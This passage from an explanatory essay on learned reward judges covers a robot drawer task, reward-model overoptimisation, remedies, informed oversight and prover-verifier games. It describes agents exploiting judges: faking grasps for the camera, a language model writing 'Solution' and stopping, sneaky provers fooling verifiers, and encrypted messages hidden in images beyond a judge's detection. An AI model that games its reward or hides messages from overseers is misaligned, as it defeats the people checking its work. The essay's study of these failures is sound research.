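They also found that a judge with fewer false positives at the start can produce a worse agent. One judge accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct number. Another accepted answers within that distance only if they were on one side of the correct number, so it passed fewer wrong answers at first. Training on the one-sided judge gave worse results, probably because it pushed the agent to guess consistently too high or too low.

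False negatives were much less harmful, even when extreme. One judge rejected every answer written in English, so at the start it rejected almost everything. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual.

The team planted these errors on a simple task, so it could trace their effects precisely. A real judge may have several such errors at once, and nobody knows what they all are.

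### What a KL penalty does to a mistake

Training usually includes something that keeps the agent close to its starting policy, and a KL penalty is the easiest version to analyse. Let π₀(i) be the starting probability of outcome i, r(i) its reward and β the strength of the penalty. The agent maximises

$$\sum_i \pi(i)\,r(i) \;-\; \beta \sum_i \pi(i)\log\frac{\pi(i)}{\pi_0(i)}$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. A multiplier λ takes care of that condition, and setting the slope for each π(i) to zero gives

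$$r(i) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(i)}{\pi_0(i)} - \beta - \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(i) \propto \pi_0(i)\,e^{r(i)/\beta}$$

because β and λ are the same for every outcome. This is the formula from the toy example of the portraits.

The following numbers are illustrative, though close to those of a real robot. Before training, the agent succeeds in 17% of attempts, handles the wrong object in 14% and fails in other ways in 69%. The judge gives these outcomes 0.70, 0.65 and 0.20, so it correctly ranks success first. With β at 0.25:

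| Outcome | Before | Reward | Factor e^(r/β) | Before × factor | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.70 | 16.4 | 2.80 | 45% |
| Wrong object | 14% | 0.65 | 13.5 | 1.88 | 30% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 2.2 | 1.54 | 25% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both more than double. Under a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more frequent whenever its reward is above the average for all attempts, which is only about 0.35 here because most attempts are poor. Wrong-object failures can therefore become more frequent without scoring higher than successes.

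Whether the judge ranks success first becomes important as the penalty weakens. These are the shares for the same scores, and for scores of 0.65 for success and 0.70 for the wrong object:

| β | Success first: success / wrong object | Wrong object first: success / wrong object |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% / 14% | 17% / 14% |
| 0.25 | 45% / 30% | 37% / 38% |
| 0.05 | 77% / 23% | 31% / 69% |
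| 0.02 | 94% / 6% | 9% / 91% |

In the middle column, more optimisation eventually eliminates wrong-object outcomes. In the right-hand column, success first rises and then collapses. At a β of 0.25, success has more than doubled in both columns, so a designer cannot tell from a rising success rate which column describes the agent.

### The wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues found this pattern in the drawer task from the first section. The cabinet's upper drawer starts partly open, and in some attempts the agent pulls it instead of the middle one. They counted an attempt as a wrong-drawer failure if it failed the task and opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. Their starting policy failed this way in 14.1% of attempts and succeeded in 17.2%.

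They then trained copies of this policy on different rewards. As a control, some copies trained on the simulator's own record of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table gives the average changes in percentage points, measured on the same 512 starting conditions:

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's probability of success | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
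| RoboReward's grade | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's record | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Success and wrong-drawer failures both rose in every Robometer run. Training on the simulator's record raised success at least as much, and the small change in wrong-drawer failures was within the margin of error. The task, starting policy and learning algorithm were the same, so the extra wrong-drawer failures must come from the judge. Three more runs with each reward gave a similar result.

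The published method rewards predicted progress at every step and ends an attempt once the probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of 4,464 drawer attempts, that cut-off accepted 73% of the successes and 89% of the wrong-drawer failures. The invented judge, which accepted 90% of successes and 95% of failures, therefore favored failures less strongly.

Robometer's scores evidently depend on the kind of task but not on which drawer the instruction names. When the team scored the same recordings with the instruction "pick up the cup", all the scores fell almost to zero. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than those that had opened the top one (0.60).

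The behaviour also carried over to a real robot arm. Luo and colleagues ran the starting policy and three trained policies per reward on a physical copy of the cabinet, with no further training and 120 trials per condition. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the policies trained on Robometer in 24.2%, and those trained on the simulator's record in 10.0%. Success rose under both rewards, from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's record. The 14.2-point gap in wrong-drawer openings has a wide 95% interval, from about 4 to 25 points, but each of the three Robometer policies made this error more often than any of the three trained on the simulator's record.

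### How 0.850 can include 0.539

Robometer's AUROC of 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts looks like a good sign, but it is an average over different kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are. Of the starting policy's 424 failed attempts, 72 opened the wrong drawer and 352 failed in some other way, usually by achieving very little. Robometer separated successes from the second group with an AUROC of 0.914 and from the first with 0.539, so

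$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539 \;+\; \frac{352}{424}\times 0.914 \;=\; 0.850$$

If every wrong-drawer failure had outscored every success, the first AUROC would have been 0 and the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. The overall AUROC mostly measures whether the judge can distinguish runs that end with an open drawer from runs in which the robot did almost nothing, which is easy.

Measuring the AUROC on only the difficult failures would be an improvement, but the KL formula suggests that it is still the wrong comparison, because a failure can become more common without outscoring success. Luo and colleagues tested this in a restricted version of the drawer task, where the agent could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that steered its movements. The later change in wrong-drawer failures had a correlation of 0.10 with the AUROC between successes and those failures, and 0.80 with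 the amount by which those failures outscored the average attempt.

The restricted version also produced the collapse in the right-hand column of the table. In one GRPO run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. An agent trained the same way on the simulator's record reached 54 successes.

### A forecast made before training

This explanation was found after the fact and could have been fitted to the results, so the best evidence for it comes from a second task. A robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy usually took the place of stacking the correct cube. In this task, wrong stacks should become more common during training if they score higher than correct stacks, not just higher than the average attempt.

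Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from the second of the two positions, whichever cube it was. With a decoy that was nearly the same red, Luo and colleagues therefore predicted trouble only if the decoy lay there. A blue decoy was easier for Robometer to tell apart, so they expected no increase when the robot trained with both decoys. They fixed each forecast before the corresponding training runs:

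| Red cube | Decoy | Forecast for wrong stacks | Wrong stacks before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First position | Nearly red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Second position | Nearly red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| First position | Nearly red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

With the simulator's verdict as the reward, wrong stacks disappeared in all three arrangements. In the two arrangements where the team expected no increase, training on Robometer raised success to 88% and 84%. Robometer was therefore a very good or very bad reward depending on how the cubes were arranged.

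The formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size. For Robometer on the drawer task, it predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-drawer failures, and the measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. For another reward, which multiplied Robometer's score by that of a small success classifier, it predicted a 27.7-point increase in success, but the measured increase was 15.5. The formula only accounts for changes in how often the agent does things it could already do, whereas real training also produces new movements. The evidence comes from one team and two simulated tasks, but the predictions could easily have failed, which makes them stronger evidence than another correlation would be.

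### When true quality falls

The drawer results illustrate a general problem. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves that low training error in a learned reward function does not guarantee low regret. Regret is how much less true reward an agent gets than the best possible agent.

The toy classifier of portraits made one mistake in a million, yet an agent that learned to produce only the pattern of dark ovals would never produce a face, so its regret would be as large as possible. If every possible kind of picture made up at least 1% of the data, a classifier with such a small error could not misjudge a whole kind of picture. The guarantee fails because the agent can find attempts that are too rare in the data to affect the error. Lee and colleagues' correlation of 0.83 between a judge's accuracy and the agent's success is compatible with this, since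 a correlation allows exceptions.

Training also changes which attempts the judge receives. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that rejected 68% of wrong solutions from a weak language model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. That measurement did not involve reinforcement learning, but as an agent improves in training, its failed attempts presumably become harder for the judge to detect too.

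The best-known measurements of this problem come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied how true quality changes as an agent optimises a learned score. Measuring this with people would have taken too many labels, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which were used to train smaller reward models. The team then optimised answers against a small model and scored them with the large one.

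They measured the distance d from the starting policy as the square root of the KL divergence, the quantity that a KL penalty limits. When the agent wrote n answers and kept the one with the highest learned score, the true score followed the first formula below. With reinforcement learning, it followed the second:

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, and this β is different from the penalty strength used earlier. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the first formula gives a true score of 0.8 at a distance of 1, which corresponds to keeping the best of about six answers. The true score peaks at 1.25 at a distance of 2.5, or the best of about 1,400 answers, then falls while the learned score keeps rising. The team chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it for n up to 60,000.

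Larger reward models and more labels gave better true scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger agent did not reach its peak noticeably sooner, though the team compared only two sizes.

Gao and colleagues also explain why random error alone cannot account for the fall in true quality. If the learned score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of any increase in the learned score would be real, so the agent would still improve. For true quality to fall, the judge's errors must be more systematic. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better from data in which that was true, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

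The same pattern appears without a separate judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without first training a reward model. The experiments used GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. In their theory and experiments, the achievable gain grows roughly as

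$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. The limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. If optimisation is already at that limit, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 12%. Their experiments again used a large reward model in place of people.

These curves help a designer who can measure true quality and sees it fall. On the drawer task, success was still rising after 40 rounds, so a designer would have seen no fall. The KL formula covers both cases. True quality falls if the highest-scoring attempts are failures, but a type of failure can become more common along with success if it merely scores above average.

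### What the remedies assume

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, and each study used only one task or a few models.

Luo and colleagues recommend collecting one batch of attempts from the starting policy, labelling each attempt by its outcome, and scoring them all with the judge. If the failure they are worried about scores higher than the attempts it could replace, the judge is unsafe as a reward. On the drawer task, the judge gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.32 across all attempts. The check needed 120 to 512 attempts, while one training run needed 5,040. The team applied it to nine sets of runs and its predictions were correct for all nine, including seven made before training. The check only works if someone has thought of the failure and the starting policy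 already makes it often enough to measure. It can't detect an exploit that the agent discovers later.

**Re-rendered scoring.** If the judge fails the check, the reward has to change. In a simulator, Luo and colleagues moved every object the instruction did not name back to its starting position, re-rendered the images and had Robometer score them. An attempt that opened only the wrong drawer then looks as if it opened nothing, and the average score for wrong-drawer failures dropped to 0.19. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the simulator's record. Wrong stacks fell to zero in the stacking arrangement where they had reached 69%. On the real arm, the new policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

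Rendering the pictures again without moving anything back did not help. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved more than 1 mm, was much worse than doing nothing. Success fell from 88 to 25 out of 512, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer. Moving the other objects back before rendering assumes that training takes place in a simulator and that unnamed objects have no reason to move. A robot that must lift a lid to reach a named cup would break the second assumption. A designer whose simulator records every position can often write a ground-truth check instead, so the method is most useful when success is hard to define but the bystander objects are easy to list.

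**Fresh labels during training.** Labels on the agent's latest attempts cover the failures it has just learned to make. Singh and colleagues got such labels by asking about high-scoring pictures. Gao and colleagues estimated, but did not test, that retraining the judge in k evenly spaced rounds adds βd log k to the final true score. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that each new judge is as good as the last and that the distances the agent moves in each round can be summed.

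Egashira and colleagues tried the strongest form of fresh label, a ground-truth check, at some training steps. Using it at one step in ten was enough to rescue most of the stalled runs. Rescuing the collapsed runs took a check at every second step, and the agent usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct working. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, retraining the judge on known exploits prevented all eight collapses, but a new search found other short strings that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

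On the drawer task, a small success classifier trained on 384 labelled attempts was a good enough reward. Some of these attempts came from agents that had trained on learned rewards, so they included the relevant failures. Starting from a different policy, training with this classifier as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. Adding Robometer's score did not help further.

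**Several judges.** If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. Real judges often share errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, nine leading language models used as judges gave only about as much information as two independent ones. A designer can also reward the agent only as far as the judges agree, which Coste and colleagues (2024) found helpful in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. This works if at least one judge catches the failure. On the drawer task, both Robometer and RoboReward scored wrong-drawer failures far above the average attempt, so combining them would probably not have solved the problem.

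**A judge kept out of training.** A second judge that never supplies rewards, like the stronger one in *Rubric Dropout*, is useful only if its weaknesses differ from those of the training judge. RoboReward gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score, 0.95, so it would have been useless for checking an agent trained on Robometer. Exploits can also transfer to a judge the agent has never trained on. Gupta and Joshi cite agents whose answers fooled both the training judge and the judge meant to measure true quality.

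**Early stopping.** Stopping training at the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve avoids the later fall in true quality, but finding the peak requires measuring true quality. A KL penalty is not obviously better. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true score depended only on how far the agent had moved from its starting policy, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping sooner. They warn that this result could depend on the training settings.

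Early stopping also assumes that the good changes come before the bad ones. On the drawer task they came together. In the runs that began from a different policy, Luo and colleagues measured both outcomes every ten rounds:

| Round | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 20 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 30 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 40 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

A designer who stopped at round 10 would have avoided most of the additional wrong-drawer failures, along with nearly all of the improvement.

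## Judging the evidence rather than the world

The wrong drawer was visible in the recordings that Robometer overrated, so a better judge of the same pictures could have rejected those attempts. Sometimes the picture itself is misleading. In another experiment from the 2017 backflip project, people judged a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. According to OpenAI, the robot learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could estimate depth, which solved this particular problem.

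### What no judge of the record can separate

A judge turns a record into a score, so two attempts that leave the same record must get the same score. The most accurate score for such a record is

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{n_{\text{real}}}{n_{\text{real}} + n_{\text{fake}}}$$

where n_real and n_fake count the real and faked successes that leave it. Suppose 100 attempts end in the same picture of a gripper over an object, and 90 of them are real grasps. The best possible judge gives all of them 0.9. If the agent then finds that the fake is easier, the shares may reverse, and a retrained judge will give the picture 0.1. That takes away the reward for faking, but it takes away the reward for grasping too.

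More evidence helps. A second camera at the side would give the real grasp and the fake different records, and the white lines did much the same with one camera. The new evidence can be fakeable, as long as faking it takes more effort than the task. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a real grasp after 40 steps earns 0.67 and a fake after 10 steps earns 0.90, so the agent learns to fake. If fooling both cameras takes 60 steps, the fake earns only 0.55, which is less than the real grasp.

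The advantage disappears if the task gets harder or the agent gets better at faking. An agent that completes a task honestly in 100 steps earns 0.37, which is less than even the 60-step fake would earn. Extra cameras are a good solution for grasping, but probably not for work that takes an honest agent months.

### A video of a bridge

In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), the alignment researcher Abram Demski imagined an agent that learns to build bridges. If a success classifier scores its work, the agent can get a high score by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its camera.

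The designer could add negative examples in which someone puts a television in front of the camera and everything afterwards looks like a success. This can work if the record includes the television's arrival, but the designer would have to think of every such trick in advance. Demski pointed out that this gets harder if the agent keeps learning while the classifier stays fixed. Asking the user questions, as Singh and colleagues do, wouldn't catch the tricks the designer missed, because a user who sees only the camera picture would label the video a success.

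### Goals about the world

A more ambitious solution is to give the agent a goal about its surroundings instead of its sensor readings. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), called this the problem of generalizable environmental goals. Their example is an agent that has to put a sandwich in a room. It has a camera and a scale, and a person presses a button whenever there is food. An object with the right weight and appearance could fool the camera, the scale and the person, and the training data would fit supplying that object as well as it fits supplying a sandwich. They thought ever more elaborate sensors were unlikely to work for highly capable systems.

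Their suggestion starts with a world model, the agent's learned description of its surroundings, which it uses to predict what it will observe. A person puts a real sandwich in the room, and the agent stores the resulting state of its world model as the goal G. A function φ reduces each state to a short list of numbers, and the value of a state S is higher the closer its list is to the goal's:

$$U(S) = -\lVert \varphi(S) - \varphi(G) \rVert$$

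Everything depends on φ. If φ keeps whatever helps to predict future observations, it can separate some fakes from the real thing:

| State | Sensors now | If the agent moves the camera | Sandwich in the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a real sandwich | Sandwich | Sandwich | Yes |
| B: a printed photograph and a rock on the scale | Sandwich | Sheet of paper | No |
| C: a simulated world connected to the agent in place of its sensors | Sandwich | Sandwich | No |

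States A and B look the same now but lead to different observations later, so φ should distinguish them. State C, a "delusion box", leads to the same observations as A for every possible action, so φ may treat the two as equal. Taylor and colleagues doubted that an agent would build a simulated world to avoid making a sandwich, but they thought it more likely when the real task was very difficult.

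Taylor and colleagues proposed excluding C by requiring φ to change only slowly. Just before the agent enters the simulation, it could still turn back and find no sandwich, so that state is far from A. Suppose the distance is 10 and φ can move by at most 1 per step. After one step into the simulation, the agent is still at least 9 away from A. But an agent that replaced its sensors gradually might cover the distance in small steps. A limit tight enough to prevent that could also make φ slow to register a real sandwich. Taylor and colleagues presented the proposal as worth exploring and said it still needed a formal statement and tests.

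Demski took up the same problem two years later. If the success classifier takes the state of the world model as its input, it should reject a video of a bridge, because the model contains a screen and no bridge. The designer can also retrain the classifier on the original examples when the agent's model of physics improves.

Because people labelled those examples, the rule "a situation that people recorded for this training set and labelled as a bridge" fits the labels at least as well as "a bridge" does, and better wherever a labeller made a mistake. More negative examples can't separate these two rules. Separating them would take a real bridge that nobody had labelled as one, but adding it to the training set means labelling it.

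Demski's tentative answer was to ask people about made-up examples, such as a bridge in a world without labellers. The intended rule accepts this bridge and the other rule rejects it. But people can judge such examples only if the agent can explain its world model in terms they understand, which is a hard problem. Demski also wasn't sure exactly how the scheme should work.

Some later systems get part of the benefit by giving the judge better access to the world. In the drawer task, re-rendered scoring used the simulator's record of every object, and *VeriCUA*'s judge inspects the application rather than screenshots. Neither learns a goal over the agent's own world model. Direct access also has to be protected from tampering by the agent, as the case of the altered test file showed.

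### Typical screwdrivers

The second problem, conservative concepts, arises even if the judge has complete information. Taylor and colleagues imagined a system that makes screwdrivers after training on detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The simplest rule that fits these examples might also accept a tiny screwdriver, which is cheaper to make. The narrowest rule accepts only the 10,000 screwdrivers in the training set, so the system could never make a new one. A conservative concept would lie between the two and accept only fairly ordinary screwdrivers.

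Taylor and colleagues considered several ways to learn a conservative concept. One is to train the system against a discriminator, but this might fail because telling objects apart can be much easier than making them. For example, if the system doesn't have the exact shades of paint used on the original screwdrivers' handles, the discriminator can always reject the screwdrivers it makes. Another option is to accept only objects that are unambiguously positive, which requires the classifier to detect when its training data leave the answer open. They weren't sure that a single sensible notion of a conservative concept exists.

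Xu and Denil later had some success with a similar idea, limiting a learned reward to states that resembled the labelled ones. But a conservative judge rejects unusual successes along with unusual failures, so an agent designed to find a better kind of screwdriver would get no reward for finding one.

Conservatism also doesn't protect against faked evidence. A conservative judge of pictures would readily accept a faked video of an ordinary bridge, because the video looks typical. This is why Taylor and colleagues assumed complete scans for the screwdrivers and treated incomplete observations as part of the other problem.

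### When the agent knows more than the judge

A judge that receives the agent's entire output may still lack the knowledge to assess it. Taylor and colleagues gave the example of a system that writes novels. It could copy an existing novel and disguise the copy with a simple rewriting scheme. Even a reader far more intelligent than the system might not notice the copying without the original for comparison.

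Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an article on a website about mathematics and AI alignment, explains why a judge's intelligence alone is not enough to evaluate an agent's work. Suppose an agent solves a sudoku that has many solutions and hands over only part of its answer. The judge can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions it finds won't match the agent's part, so it can't tell whether that part can be completed. In this case, rewarding the agent for showing the rest is an easy fix.

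Hidden messages are a harder case. Suppose the agent has to draw cats without hiding messages in the pictures, and the last digits of the pixel values should be random. A well-encrypted message also looks random, so the judge has to give clean and tampered pictures the same score, and the agent has no incentive to leave the messages out. An agent can prove that a picture contains a message by decoding it, but it has no comparable short proof that a picture is clean.

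Paul Christiano's main hope for judges under this kind of pressure is an overseer that is more capable than the agent and can also see some of its reasoning. The overseer has to know everything the agent knows, and greater capability alone doesn't guarantee that. Even a brilliant reader will miss that a novel was copied if they have never come across the original. Access to the agent's reasoning could supply the missing knowledge, but only if the overseer understands how the agent represents what it knows.

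An agent may have learned from long experience that an action works, even though nobody can say why. A judge that rejected all such actions would discard much of what the agent had learned. Rejecting whatever isn't understood also has no clear limit, because nearly every action has some consequences that nobody understands.

Another objection is that the agent may fool the judge without ever thinking about doing so. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, including reasoning about an unrelated subject that happens to trigger a flaw in the judge. The language model that learned to write "Solution" and stop did not need a plan to deceive its judge, and an overseer who searched its reasoning for one might have found nothing. This seems to me a sound objection to relying on visible intentions, although an overseer could still compare successive versions of the agent and look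 for behaviour that has no good explanation.

### An imitator and a distinguisher

If judging an output on its merits is too hard, the judge can instead assess whether a trusted person might have produced it. In Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, Jessica Taylor compared two ways to train an agent to this standard. One uses an imitator that answers questions and a distinguisher that predicts whether an answer came from the imitator or a person. GAIL has the same arrangement, with the discriminator as the distinguisher.

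This method exposes some failures clearly. If people always solve the sudokus in the training data and the imitator can't, the distinguisher only has to check the grid. But the method can miss hidden messages. If people photograph their drawings of cats and the imitator adds encrypted messages to its photographs, an ideal discriminator could detect the difference, but the distinguisher can't, so training won't remove it.

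The alternative is retrodiction. The imitator gives a probability for each possible answer, and its score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. Suppose the last three binary digits of a person's picture are random, so each of the eight patterns is equally likely. An imitator that gives each pattern a probability of 1/8 scores −2.08. One that puts half its probability on one pattern that carries a message, and spreads the other half evenly over all eight, averages about −2.50. Favoring the message therefore lowers the imitator's score, even if no judge has detected it.

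Retrodiction also has weaknesses. An agent may be able to imitate a person efficiently without being able to calculate the probability of the person's answer. And a score of −2.08 doesn't show whether the imitator is any good, whereas it is easy to check whether a sudoku solution is wrong. Language models avoid the first problem because they calculate a probability for every token, and their pretraining uses this kind of score, but reinforcement learning on a judge's verdicts gives up this advantage.

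### Meeting halfway

Imitation also fails if the agent can't do what the person does. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the person imitate the agent too. He calls the person Hugh, the agent Arthur and the discriminator Eva. Eva tries to tell Hugh's attempts from Arthur's, and Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh also tries to pass for Arthur, but only in ways that still complete the task.

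Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* illustrates this with a video game. Hugh sometimes collects a star, which Arthur can't learn to do. Eva may then learn that any player who collects a star is human, and Arthur may waste time chasing stars when it could have matched Hugh's score in other ways. Hugh looks at Eva's rule and stops collecting stars. After retraining, Eva has to find another difference, and the process repeats until the remaining differences concern the task itself.

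Eva has to train against all of Arthur's past strategies as well as the latest one, or the two could keep cycling through the same strategies. Ma and colleagues later kept old negatives for much the same reason. Hugh also has to understand Eva's rule well enough to avoid it, either from a readable model or by trial and error.

Arthur can learn only behavior in the "intersection" of its abilities and Hugh's. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, each can cross the room, but neither can do it in a way that Eva would attribute to the other. Christiano hoped that people assisted by earlier AI systems could gradually extend the range of tasks. The scheme also assumes from the start that Eva can learn to tell success from failure. It handles irrelevant differences between person and agent well, but it doesn't help Eva detect a hidden message or a gripper placed so that it only appears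 to succeed.

### A prover and a smaller verifier

Prover-verifier games are meant to make the agent's work easier to judge. Cem Anil and colleagues introduced them in 2021, and Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied them to school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). The prover is a large language model that writes solutions, and the verifier is a smaller one that scores them. An instruction tells the prover to play either a helpful role, writing correct solutions, or a sneaky role, writing incorrect ones. In both roles, its solutions should convince the verifier.

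The ideal outcome has two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover is correct and the verifier accepts its solutions. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Real models achieve neither exactly, so Kirchner and colleagues looked for approximate versions.

Each round has two phases:

1. A fresh copy of the verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
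2. A fresh copy of the prover trains on the new verifier's scores in both roles, using a separate set of problems.

Only the collection of solutions carries over between rounds. The reward in the second phase depends on V′, the verifier's score minus the average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role:

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

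In the helpful role, a correct solution with a V′ of 1.5 earns 1.5, and an incorrect one with 0.8 earns −0.8. A correct solution with −0.4 earns −1, so a solution that is correct but unconvincing is penalized. The team also tried a reward that gave a fixed penalty to every solution that didn't fit the role. Training went worse, and they suspect that the two roles drifted into different styles, which let the verifier judge by style instead of correctness.

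With the first reward, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool each new verifier. After the first round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power also withstood every separate attack of up to 8,000 steps. Some attacks still fooled those with a thousandth for several more rounds. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, possibly because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

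The team then asked contractors to check solutions within 45 seconds each. A prover trained only to get the right answer wrote solutions that became long and eventually almost unreadable, and the contractors judged them less accurately and more slowly. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds. By the end they were as easy to check as the starting model's, and far more of them were correct. This result is valuable because the training used no human judgement, so the benefit carried over from a small model to people. The contractors also found it harder to spot errors in the sneaky prover's later solutions, although that comparison comes from a pilot study whose design flaws the team acknowledged.

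Making solutions clearer reduced their accuracy, an effect that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the loss in that experiment at about 20 percentage points, with 60% accuracy compared with 80% for a prover trained only on correctness. They separated solving problems from making the solutions checkable, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. A solver first trains only to get the right answer. A translator then learns to rewrite the solver's work so that the verifier can check it, while keeping the final answer. The sneaky version of the translator receives the correct answer so that it can avoid it.

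| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. The ordinary game may look worse here than it should because its prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, a possible cause that Kim and Lee mention. They ran no test with people and report only that the translations generally became shorter and better organised. The models were small and old, with a 2023 Llama model as solver and translator, so the result is better evidence that the method can work than of how well it would work today.

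A translation can also be easy to check without showing how the solver reached its answer. That is acceptable in mathematics, where a valid proof is enough whoever wrote it. It is less reassuring when the judge has to assess the agent's knowledge, as with the copied novel.

Both experiments relied on problems with known answers, which determined what counted as helpful or sneaky. Kirchner and colleagues hope that training on such problems will carry over to problems without known answers, but they didn't test this. They also note that some judgements are hard to explain, such as recognising a particular person's face. The tasks that made learned judges attractive may therefore be among the hardest to turn into checkable proofs. In a related proposal called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers before a human judge.

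### A judge that keeps moving

An oversight league extends the idea of training both sides together. The agent competes with an evaluator, a judge that never stops learning, and the aim is to keep the evaluator slightly ahead. The scheme assumes that any fixed judge will fail once the agent becomes capable enough, and that even a brief lead for the agent could be disastrous. It borrows from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, which trained against a league of current and past opponents.

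The agent and the evaluator each train against the other's latest and earlier versions. The evaluator can also train against simulated future versions of the agent, and on inputs with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. In "contrastive dreaming", a search alters an input until the evaluator gives it an extremely high score, and the result becomes a negative example. Nguyen and colleagues similarly retrained classifiers on meaningless high-scoring pictures, but new searches could still fool the retrained classifiers.

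Critics raised the more basic objection that the evaluator learns what people want only from a fixed set of examples at the start, and many different standards fit those examples. Competition may make the evaluator harder to fool by one of these standards, but that standard may not be the intended one. For instance, the evaluator could become an excellent judge of whatever makes people press a "like" button. The scheme's proposer answered that the agent would supply an endless stream of negative examples, but conceded that these might not fully teach the evaluator what people want. He considered image generators mixed evidence, since training against a discriminator brings their pictures close to real photographs but leaves visible flaws.

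The objection is convincing, because the agent's attempts don't come with correct labels. If the evaluator treats them all as failures, it will also learn to reject successes, as GAIL's discriminator did in the grid world. Contrastive dreaming has the same weakness, since it assumes that anything with an extremely high score is fake. In the prover-verifier games, the verifiers' training solutions were labelled using known answers, and even that didn't guarantee the intended result. In one variant, Kirchner and colleagues dropped the two roles and trained the prover only to raise the verifier's score, while the verifier kept learning from correctly labelled solutions. The verifier became harder to exploit in some tests, but in another pilot with the same kind of flaws, the contractors' accuracy didn't improve significantly.

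A league also can't create evidence that the record lacks. With only the original camera view of the gripper, the evaluator could only learn to accept both the real grasp and the fake or to reject both, however long the two sides trained.

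## Whether an agent should aim at a judge's verdict

Every method so far uses a judge's verdicts to change an agent, but the finished agent may not itself be trying to get high verdicts. Training made the robot in the drawer task open the wrong drawer more often, but the robot could not aim at Robometer's score because it acts only on its observations, which contain no information about the score. A language model, however, can know that something grades its work, guess what the grader will pass and choose its answer accordingly.

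In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that nobody should build agents that aim at a judge's verdicts. He did not object to training agents on verdicts, and much of the later debate is about whether such training produces the kind of agent he warned against.

### An agent that searches for high ratings

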